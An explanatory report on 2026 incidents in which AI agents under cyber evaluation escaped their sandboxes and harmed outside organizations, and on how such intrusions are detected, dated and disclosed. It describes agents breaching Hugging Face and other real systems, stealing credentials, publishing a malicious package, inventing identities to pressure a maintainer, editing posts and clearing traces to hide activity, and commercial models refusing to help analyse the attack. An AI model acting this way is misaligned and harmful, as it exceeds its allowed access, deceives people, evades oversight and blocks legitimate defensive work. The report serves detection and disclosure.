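# Detecting and disclosing harm that AI agents cause to uninvolved third parties

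## The parties involved and the cases known so far

An AI agent can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test and do not know that one took place. This happened repeatedly in 2026, when agents being tested by several AI companies and a British government institute broke into or acted against outside organizations. Some of those organizations learned of it only when the company behind the model told them. Detecting such harm means establishing that it happened, who was affected and which agent caused it, while disclosing it means telling those affected and often the authorities and the public.

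One case arose from an exercise written by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for the firms that train them. The exercise was about a disloyal employee trying to get at an employer's database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the employer, but their background check missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Anthropic ran the exercise on its model Claude Opus 4.7 and told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, although the connection was open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model had trouble reaching its simulated target in four separate attempts, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four attempts the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the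 company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A fuller account published in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

### Agents, sandboxes and cyber evaluations

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop. It receives a goal, issues a command or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses the next step, often for hundreds of steps without a person approving each one. A run, or evaluation run, is one attempt by an agent at one test task. The Claude runs that ended in break-ins each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A run's transcript is the full record of the attempt, including the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

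Evaluators normally put the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from their other systems and usually from the internet. A cyber evaluation measures how well the agent can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Many use capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent is therefore told to attack something, usually without being told how. Larger exercises use a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real one, so the agent can't conclude from a realistic-looking target alone that it has left the exercise.

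Evaluators also switch safeguards off. Released models come with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block requests for dangerous cyber work, and evaluators learn little about what a determined attacker could get out of a model that keeps refusing. Removing the filters lets them measure the model's underlying capability, which developers need to know when deciding what protections the released version should have. The model's training stays in place, and the Claude models in the cases Anthropic reported in July had been through their usual safety training. But without the filters, preventing harm depends almost entirely on the sandbox. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident described below, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more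 than a hundredfold under the software and instructions it uses in its products.

### Who is involved

The developer is the company that trained the model, whether or not it ran the test. The evaluator is whoever builds or runs the test. This may be the developer itself, a contractor such as Irregular, or a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In the shared-name case, Irregular and Anthropic split this role, with Irregular building the environment and Anthropic running its model in it. The two companies made different assumptions about the internet connection, and Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between them.

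An affected organization is one that had no part in the test but whose systems, accounts or data an agent reached without permission. It may be a large company with a security team or a small site like the one at the shared-name domain, which Irregular says lacked several common protections.

There is often a platform between the evaluator and the affected organization. GitHub hosts software projects, PyPI is the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and cloud hosts such as Modal rent out computing. An agent can misuse a platform without breaking into it, and the misuse then harms the platform's other users. Sometimes only the platform can contact those users. After its own incident, AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with.

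The people whose data the affected organization holds are the furthest removed of these parties. They have usually never heard of the evaluator, and they depend on a chain of other parties to tell them what happened. In a few cases, an agent contacted people directly with messages written to deceive them.

### What the agents did

The most extensive known break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then looked for the answers to the test, which they reasoned Hugging Face might hold. Over three days they ran their own commands on 41 of the platform's production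 servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied portions of private datasets into public ones. The agents had been leaving notes for one another on the package server. Redwood Research, which examined the incident with the evaluation organization METR, put the number of agents involved at roughly 1,200.

The agents also reached parties other than Hugging Face. One agent took control of a container, a self-contained computing environment, belonging to a customer of Modal. The customer had left an application open to anyone on the internet, and the agent launched the attack from the container. Modal's own platform was not breached. Agents also used someone's account on a storage service that OpenAI identifies only as "Organization 1". That user's credential had already leaked publicly, and the agents kept stolen credentials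 and attack code in the account for several days. OpenAI found no sign that the service was affected beyond that one account.

Anthropic has reported four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Besides the shared-name break-in, the most serious involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on the real PyPI to get a fictional company's machines to install it. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The agent had never targeted that company, but it collected the company's credentials and used them to get into a database. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way back to the view that everything around it was simulated.

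An unreleased Anthropic research model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic first found this somewhat encouraging, but then re-ran the model from points in the same transcript. In most of the re-runs the model continued the attack, so the stop may have been luck. The fourth incident, in January 2026, is the earliest. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely and tentatively considers it no worse than the others.

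Other developers' models also got out of Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular identified no impact beyond that site's own data. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a weakness in another company's systems, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such cases. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real, and that it caused no harm.

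The number of separate events depends on how they are counted. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed this for all four developers. Constantin concludes that the pattern was substantially one problem at one supplier. That seems right for the shared-name break-ins, in which models from different developers attacked the same real domain, so adding up the developers' announcements overstates the number of victims. It fits Anthropic's other incidents less well, because Anthropic found each of its first three in a different scenario, though all three involved the open connection. Irregular puts the rate of incidents below one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first count, six runs in 141,006, comes to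 about one in 23,500. Since Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a single model release, even rates this low will occasionally produce a break-in.

AISI's case differs in that the agents tried to manipulate people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted to solve cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it ran it, but in an isolated environment made for the purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious,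 and one used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly visible. In October, AISI (2026) still held that no real-world harm had resulted, though it had earlier conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Some agents have tried to hack third parties during tasks that appear to have been ordinary data retrieval, such as looking up prescription statistics. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. They found agents using the service to reach pages they could not otherwise open. When normal requests failed, the agents tried to hack three data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.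 The researchers saw no attempt succeed, and they linked the attempts on two of the providers to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own.

It is harder to say how much the agents obtained in Australia. On the day those findings appeared, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Working only from public data, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that the agents had accessed staging environments, the copies of a website on which its owners test changes. They also found that the records left by some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible. Public evidence therefore cannot rule out access to sensitive data, even though the scanning records show no successful attempts.

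The same kind of activity affected many more sites. In *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, Smalley (2026) counts 55, including the FBI's crime data site and the Mayo Clinic, and notes that most of the data was public. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe crude, failed attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada. Willison recounts that the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own platforms and found unauthorized edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison also lists a report by three outside researchers that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software, in May.

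By October, cases involving other developers were also known. Anthropic disclosed activity by its agents on websites it did not name. The New York Times, as quoted by Willison, reported, citing two sources, that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection kept by a research group that studies AI behavior, includes attempts by MiniMax, GLM and Grok models to get around registration and bot checks at the Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. No attempt was shown to have succeeded. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes three events in October involving the company Trajectory Labs in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. During an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model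 behaves as its developer intends, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data.

### Three ways out of a test

At OpenAI in July, the agents got past the evaluator's barriers by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. At Irregular, someone had left the test connected to the internet by mistake, while the models' instructions described a sealed simulation. AISI connected its test deliberately so that its agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment soon enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer AISI's standard practice. The data-retrieval agents fall between OpenAI's case and AISI's, because they had some web access by design and used outside services to get more than the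 design allowed.

In a test that should be sealed, any connection to an outside address is a sign of trouble. But when the evaluator has allowed internet access, outside connections are normal, and somebody has to judge which ones were improper.

None of the three causes explains how far an agent went once it had reached real systems. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that its models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Irregular likewise saw nothing notable in the behavior of any particular model. By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of its July explanation. It concluded that its models' reasoning had been biased toward treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. When its researchers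 edited the PyPI transcript to make the simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a rebuilt version of that task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Although the open connection was the same kind of fault for every model, the size of the damage depended a good deal on the model.

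Clearer instructions would probably help, but only partly. Anthropic thinks its models would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of bounds, and its agents still went outside the scope. However, the prompt did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet.

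In nearly every case, the agent's task was blocked. Neither Opus 4.7 nor Anthropic's research model could reach its simulated target. AISI found that a faulty prompt in some runs had made the exercise look unsolvable by legitimate means, although agents also strayed in runs where the instructions were complete. OpenAI has the clearest numbers. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another. The data-retrieval agents turned to hacking after ordinary requests had failed. An evaluator reviewing its past tests could reasonably start with the ones that were never solved.

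### Dwell time, notification lag and attribution

Two intervals measure how long an affected organization remains unaware of harm. Dwell time is the number of days from an intruder's first access until anyone discovers the intrusion. Notification lag is the time from a developer's or evaluator's discovery of harm until the affected organization is told. Suppose an agent enters a company's database on May 1, and the developer comes across the transcript on July 24 and telephones the company on July 27. The dwell time is 84 days and the notification lag is three. A developer can therefore notify a company promptly and still leave it exposed for nearly three months.

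Attribution means establishing which agent, and so which developer, caused an intrusion. It is usually hard with human intruders because they hide, but with AI agents some of the difficulty comes from how the tests work. Several developers' models attacked one domain through the same faulty exercise, and at AISI one developer's agent picked up an access token that another's had left behind, so tracing the token leads to the wrong company. Outsiders have even less evidence. Cable and colleagues had to link agents to OpenAI by shared targets, tactics and timing, and Transluce's collection includes a series of searches through historical newspapers whose model and operator are both still unknown.

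## Estimating how long an intrusion can go unnoticed

Security companies have for years measured dwell time, how long human intruders go undetected, and their figures are the obvious starting point for estimating how long an agent's intrusion might stay hidden. Mandiant, the part of Google Cloud that investigates break-ins for organizations, has a series of figures going back to 2011. The latest edition, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

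Mandiant defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before anyone detects the attack. The end date is usually easy to establish because somebody remembers the alert, phone call or ransom note. To find the start date, investigators have to search the logs for the earliest sign of malicious activity. If the organization has deleted its oldest logs, they have to use the earliest surviving trace instead, which makes the dwell time too short, especially for the longest intrusions. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an average dwell time of 393 days for cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden backdoor that attackers install on network equipment. An organization that keeps its logs for the standard 90 days can't work out how such an intruder got in.

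### The industry figures

The median dwell time across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, but the spread was wide. About 41.5 percent of the intrusions were discovered within a week, while about 38 percent lasted more than a month and nearly 12 percent more than six months. The median is still far below its 2011 level of 416 days, though it has risen since its low of 10 in 2023.

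How long an intrusion lasts varies with who discovers it:

| How the organization found out | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools | 52% | 9 days | 10 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days | 11 days |
| The attacker, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 7 days | 5 days |
| All cases | 100% | 14 days | 11 days |

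Mandiant's text and yearly table give 25 days, while a chart in the same edition gives 26. An organization that learns of an intrusion from an AI developer belongs in this group.

The type of intruder makes an even larger difference. The median was nine days for ransomware cases, but 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false or stolen identities. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 days to 14 largely to these long-running operations. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, put more weight on attackers' growing skill at evading defenses when announcing the results in *M-Trends 2026*. The difference matters because if Mandiant simply handled more espionage in 2025, the median would rise even though no type of intruder had become harder to find.

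The same problem affects comparisons between security companies. One that mostly handles ransomware will publish a shorter dwell time than one that mostly handles espionage, even if their clients are equally watchful. Within Mandiant's own data, the espionage median is more than 13 times the ransomware median. Companies can also define dwell time differently. One that reports an average instead of a median will publish a larger number, because a few intrusions last for years. Including the days needed to expel the intruder, as well as the days needed to find it, also increases the number. Before using a published dwell time as a benchmark, a reader should check which kinds of cases it covers and which event marks the end of the count.

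### Intrusions that never enter the data

An intrusion appears in these statistics only if somebody discovers it and then brings in an investigator, so the 14-day median excludes intrusions that nobody noticed, however long they lasted. The median for all intrusions is presumably higher, but nobody can calculate it from Mandiant's cases without knowing how many intrusions are missing.

Mandiant's clients also differ from many of the organizations that AI agents have reached. High-tech companies accounted for 17 percent of its 2025 investigations and financial companies for 14.6 percent. The little-known site that Claude Opus 4.7 mistook for its fictional target, or an open-source project with a handful of maintainers, would probably never commission such an investigation. Organizations like these are also less likely to have anyone watching for intruders, so a median from companies with security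 budgets probably understates how long intrusions into them go unnoticed.

The intruders in Mandiant's data were overwhelmingly people. Mandiant found criminals and spies using language models to write more convincing lures and help malware avoid detection, but it doesn't consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI. Its figures contain little or no information about agents acting on their own.

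The known cases of any new kind of intrusion also lean toward those found quickly. Mandiant groups cases by the year in which it identified the activity, so its 2025 data include break-ins that began years earlier. Intrusions by agents have no such backlog. The earliest one that Anthropic has reported took place in January 2026, and an intrusion that began then cannot yet have a recorded dwell time of a year. Any that will take two years to find are still missing from the record.

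### Dates in the AI cases

The incidents at Hugging Face, AISI and Anthropic have published dates, although Anthropic gives only the month for some of its own. All dates below are in 2026. The last column shows the time from the start of the activity until anyone discovered it.

| Case | Activity began | Activity ended | Affected organization noticed | Developer or evaluator noticed | Dwell time |
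|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | July 9; production systems breached from July 11 | July 13 | Between July 13 and 16 | July 19; linked to Hugging Face on July 20 | 2 to 7 days |
| User account at "Organization 1" (OpenAI's agents) | July 9 | July 13 | Not reported | July 19 or 20 | 10 or 11 days |
| Open-source project (AISI's test) | July 25 | July 28 | Code challenged publicly while the agent was still active | July 28 | 3 days at most |
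| Anthropic's first three incidents | April for the earliest | When each run ended, after 10 to 34 hours of work | Two had not noticed when told; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on July 30 | July 24 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | When the run ended, after 10 to 34 hours of work | Not reported | August | 6 to 8 months |

Hugging Face's detection time is given as a range because the start of the intrusion and the date of detection are both uncertain. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 (the evening of July 8 in California) to 14:14 UTC on July 13. The agents spent the early part of that period getting into position through other parties' systems, and OpenAI dates the compromise of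 Hugging Face's production systems to July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, gives the detection date only as "earlier this week". Measured from the breach of production, the company may have detected the intrusion in as little as two days. It noticed several days before OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data.

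OpenAI found that its agents had used leaked Hugging Face user tokens on May 13 and again on May 26, when they created a repository and set up a small web proxy on the platform. The May 26 activity arose in unrelated research work, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July incident. But the agents used other people's accounts without permission, so a strict count would list this activity separately, with a start date about two months before anything in the Hugging Face row.

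In AISI's case, the people affected and the evaluator noticed different things within the same few days. A maintainer saw code that should not be accepted, but this did not reveal that a government institute's test had gone wrong. AISI learned of the problem on the morning of July 28, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and it shut down every run within about an hour.

A similar gap appears in one of Anthropic's first three incidents. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but this did not reveal the break-in at the security company whose scanner had run the package. Anthropic worked that out from the transcript on July 24. Anyone filling in a table like this one has to decide whether finding one part of an attack counts as discovering the intrusion. In this case it does not, because the company whose database the agent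 opened learned nothing from the package's removal.

Anthropic's cases also fit awkwardly with Mandiant's definition, which assumes that the intruder is still present at discovery. Even the longest run, at 34 hours, would fill less than 2 percent of the shortest possible interval for the April incident. No agent was present in the victim's systems for the rest of those three months, but the exposure continued, because stolen credentials normally keep working until somebody changes them and a company has no reason to fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The table includes that exposure because it measures from first access to discovery, whereas counting only the time the intruder was present would put the same incident at about a day.

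An intruder can do serious damage even in a short dwell time. According to OpenAI, the agents at Hugging Face went from running code in a single worker process to administrative control across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. Human criminals can also move quickly. Kutscher reports that when one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time before the handover has fallen from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. An organization that notices an intrusion after two days has done well by industry standards, but may still have lost whatever the intruder came for.

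The sample is tiny and largely self-selected, since nearly all the dates come from three organizations that investigated their own tests and chose to publish. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier. Any long dwell times at developers that never searched their transcripts, or searched them and didn't publish, are missing from the table. An average of the last column would therefore not be a reliable estimate for AI agents in general.

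### When the victim never notices

Dwell time ends when anyone discovers the intrusion, including an outsider. An organization deciding how much to trust its own defenses needs to know how long it would take to notice an intrusion without help. For Hugging Face, that time is a few days. For the two companies that Anthropic reached in July, it is unknown, because Anthropic told them before they had noticed anything. A company broken into on April 30 and told on July 27 had gone 88 days without noticing, and might have found the intrusion the next day or never.

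Statisticians call an observation like this censored, meaning that its true value is unknown but larger than a known figure. Leaving out such cases because they have no detection date removes the organizations that were slowest to notice, which makes detection look faster than it is.

Suppose agents break into seven organizations. Four notice on their own, after 2, 4, 9 and 20 days. The other three still haven't noticed when a developer tells them, after 88, 95 and 200 days. The median time to notice across all seven is the fourth value, 20 days. This median is exact even though we don't know how long the last three would have taken to notice on their own, because each would have taken more than 20 days. An analyst who drops those three gets a median of 6.5 days, about a third of the correct figure.

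The average is a worse measure than the median here. If the analyst treats 88, 95 and 200 as the days on which those organizations noticed, the average is about 60 days, and the true average must be higher. If four of the seven organizations had never noticed, the analyst could not calculate the median either, and could report only that it exceeded some figure.

Sorting the values works here because every warning came late. Suppose the developer had also warned an eighth organization on day 5, before it noticed the intrusion. That organization might have taken six days or six hundred to notice on its own, so it has no obvious place in the order. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial before it ends. For each day when at least one organization notices, the analyst takes the organizations that were still unaware and had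 not been warned, and calculates the share that remain unaware after that day. Multiplying these shares together up to a given day gives the estimated proportion of all organizations that would still be unaware by then without a warning.

| Day | Still unaware and not yet told | Notice on this day | Estimated share still unaware afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
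| 9 | 5 | 1 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 60% × 3/4 = 45% |

The organization that received the call on day 5 counts as unaware on days 2 and 4 and then drops out, so the third row starts with five organizations instead of six. The estimated share still unaware falls below half on day 20, so the median is again 20 days.

The method assumes that the timing of the warning is unrelated to how good the organization is at noticing intrusions. This is fairly reasonable for Anthropic's first three incidents, since OpenAI's announcement about a different set of victims prompted the search. The assumption would fail if developers tended to find the cases in which an agent had acted clumsily, because victims are also most likely to notice those.

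Mandiant's nine-day median for intrusions found internally has the same weakness as the 6.5 days in the example, because it covers only the 52 percent of organizations that found the intruder themselves. Only about 26 percent of all the organizations in the data are therefore known to have noticed on their own within roughly nine days. For the 48 percent that heard from somebody else, the time until they were told is a lower limit on how long they would have taken to notice. A security manager who reads the median as "we would probably notice within nine days" is ignoring these censored cases.

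The AI cases don't provide enough data to estimate a median time to detection. The people known to have noticed something for themselves, at Hugging Face and in the open-source project, did so within about a week. Counting only those cases would make agents' intrusions appear to come to light faster than the typical intrusion by a human, but it would leave out two companies that had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them. Including those two gives as many censored cases as completed ones, and there isn't enough information to put the other affected organizations in the table in either group.

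### Sooner or later than human intruders

The best reason to expect early discovery is that agents generate a lot of conspicuous activity. The ones that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour for four and a half days, and OpenAI reports that its agents also made exploitation attempts that failed. Failed commands and refused logins can leave traces for defenders to investigate. Earlier that month, agents had sent so much traffic through OpenAI's internal package server that it stopped working. Human spies, by contrast, rely on tools already present on the victim's systems, use as little of their own malware as they can and remove their traces, according to Mandiant. An intruder that takes none of these precautions should be discovered in less than 122 days on a monitored network.

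Anthropic found that Claude did not try to conceal evidence of its actions in any of its four incidents, but this is a poor guide to how agents behave in general. The agent in AISI's test tried to hide by editing its earlier posts when challenged and by routing traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from. The Tor traffic set off AISI's alarm. The agents at Hugging Face encrypted many of their payloads and worked through a succession of short-lived sandboxes, and Hugging Face had to separate the real damage from decoy activity. This made the attack harder to understand, whether or not the agents intended it to.

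Early discovery is also more likely because, unlike a human intruder, an AI agent leaves a full transcript outside the victim's network, with a company that has every reason to read it. Anthropic found the first three incidents about a day after it started looking. But a transcript does not guarantee discovery by any particular date. These transcripts had been available since April, and nobody had checked them for intrusions. The fourth incident took longer to find because the first search did not include its transcripts.

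A short intrusion gives the victim little chance to catch the intruder in the act. An espionage group that stays for months has to keep connecting, and each connection is another opportunity for somebody to notice. Claude's runs were over in a day or two. After that, the victim could learn of the break-in only by going back through old logs, which few organizations do without a reason. The techniques weren't conspicuous either. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the models got in through weak passwords, pages that required no login and other basic faults, and a login with a valid password looks much like any other.

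Agents under test also skip the steps that alert many victims of human intruders. Attackers notified the victim in 14 percent of Mandiant's cases, and in 44 percent of those involving ransomware, but an agent looking for a hidden piece of text has no ransom to demand. Outside bodies such as the police notified the victim in another 34 percent, sometimes after finding the stolen data for sale or in an extortion threat. Data that an agent takes during a test may stay in the evaluator's own files, although at Hugging Face the agents copied private material into public datasets. Without such signs, a victim that misses the intrusion depends almost entirely on the developer or evaluator to find it.

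The known cases support both short and long estimates. Hugging Face noticed its intrusion quickly, but it has automated detection and faced a very large number of agents for days. The companies in Anthropic's incidents each faced a single agent for a day or two at a time, and at least one of them had weak defenses. Because the cases differ in all three respects, they can't show which mattered most. A reasonable working estimate is a few days for a sustained attack on a well-monitored platform. For a brief intrusion at a small organization, it is however long the agent's developer takes to look for it, which was up to eight months in Anthropic's incidents. Developers and evaluators have been adding live monitoring since the summer, so that delay should shrink for new tests.

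A good starting point for reviewing past tests is the first day the test environment could have reached the internet, even if it was documented as sealed. The industry median of 14 days is a poor guide, because an evaluator that checked only that far back would miss half of even the human intrusions in Mandiant's data, and would have missed Anthropic's April and January incidents.

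## Finding and reconstructing an intrusion from the affected organization's side

An affected organization usually has only an alert, a strange file or a phone call to work backward from, while a developer can look for an intrusion in its own transcripts. Incident responders generally notice the intrusion, preserve the evidence, contain the attack, build a timeline, list the credentials and data the intruder touched, and try to establish who was responsible. These six steps overlap, and later findings often change earlier conclusions.

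Hugging Face went through all six in July 2026 and has described them in unusual detail. Its main account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), was published on July 27. On the same day, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for security professionals, released *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which gives general guidance based partly on a briefing by Hugging Face's response team.

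### Noticing the intrusion

Hugging Face's security tools recorded signs of the agents before anyone knew there was an intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze, reports that several layers of the defenses produced alerts, but nothing raised their priority as they accumulated. SANS, a security training institute, describes the agents' early probing as a series of low-confidence signals, each below the threshold for escalation. Such thresholds exist because a large public platform receives too many odd requests to investigate every one.

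Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security records and pick out what deserves attention. The company credits its discovery of the attack to correlating several signals, which means recognizing that events recorded by different systems belong together. For example, a machine might read a file it has never needed before, request a new access token and then contact an unfamiliar website. Each event might be harmless, but all three within a few minutes are hard to explain innocently.

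Correlation probably worked, but late, which would explain why Hugging Face credits it while noze's summary says it was missing. The individual alerts ranked too low to interrupt anyone while the agents were busiest, and the automated triage connected them afterward. The timing probably didn't help, since the agents got into production on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. When it announced the post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) advised other organizations to set up detection that links activity across agents, identities and systems, instead of judging alerts one at a time.

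SANS also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential, so a single attempt is strong evidence of an intruder, and agents have trouble telling decoys from real ones. Decoys are one of the few measures a small organization could afford. However, the Hugging Face incident did not test them, and the argument for them rests on the judgment of the security professionals who reviewed it.

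Organizations with fewer resources have mostly depended on luck or on other people. The two companies that Anthropic first reached in July had noticed nothing. In AISI's case, a maintainer read the submitted code and rejected it. Hexnode, a software vendor that summarized the incident, notes that the agent had also planted prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of any AI system that reads them. A project that left its code review to an AI tool might therefore have fared worse.

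Conspicuous traffic can also go unexplained for months. On June 17, AI agents looking for school statistics made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude attempt to break through its filters. Transluce told the department 100 days later, on September 25, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The department then reviewed the matter and found no effect on its services. Its staff may well have seen the surge in June, but they could not have determined from the number of requests that AI agents were behind it.

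### Preserving evidence and containing the attack

Containing an attack often destroys evidence, so responders try to preserve the evidence first. Rebuilding a server erases its disk and memory, and a cloud container's logs may vanish when it shuts down. But copying everything first gives a fast intruder time to spread. A common compromise is to disconnect a machine from the network and leave it otherwise untouched until someone has copied it. Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access.

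Evidence on a compromised machine may already be incomplete. According to noze, some of the agents' activity on the final day was cleanup. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by Swarm traces based on public records, also describes attempts by the agents to remove traces of their work. Log copies stored somewhere the intruder never reached are therefore better evidence than the originals.

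While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face's team also retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the hijacked container on Modal. Few victims will ever have such a record of an attack from the attacker's side. Other organizations shouldn't plan to retrieve logs this way, because a machine that an intruder has taken over usually belongs to another victim. It is safer to ask the machine's owner or the hosting company to save the logs immediately, before they expire.

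To contain the attack, the company closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their foothold, and revoked the credentials it knew they had taken. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution, hired outside forensic specialists, and reported the incident to the police. SANS reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Its responders had found pieces of benchmark code across its systems and could not tell them from real rootkits (malware that hides an intruder's presence).

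The Cloud Security Alliance recommends rebuilding rather than reconstructing an attacker's steps when some of those steps may be imaginary. This is good advice for restoring a service safely. But a rebuilt server doesn't show whose data an agent read on the old one, so an organization that may have to warn its users still needs a timeline.

### Building the timeline

Hugging Face's reconstruction, as Schneier quotes it, began with the agents' logs from the hijacked container. The team extracted the commands and matched them to its own records, particularly those of the servers that process datasets. Matching matters because a command found only in the agent's log may have failed or gone to another target, and an entry found only in the victim's log may come from an ordinary user. When the two match in time and content, the investigator knows that the agent issued the command and that it arrived.

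Hugging Face's interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, fewer than three per cluster on average. The daily counts below come from noze's summary.

| Date (UTC) | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a way to send commands |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
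| July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking into production systems and spreading between clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Moving through the internal network with stolen credentials |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

Nearly 44 percent of the recorded activity took place on July 11. An organization with only its own logs would have seen little of the previous two days, when the agents were mostly on other parties' systems, and might have dated the start of the attack to July 11. The recorded total is a minimum because the team recovered only some of the agents' logs.

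According to the company's account, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the attack route that worked was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. Sorting through all of them by hand was impractical, so the team used language models.

The first AI models that Hugging Face tried refused to help. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the commercial models' safety filters treated requests to explain an attack like requests to carry one out. Noze's summary names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) also identifies them as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The team ran it on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the evidence outside the company. Hugging Face reported the problem to the providers but said it was not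 arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

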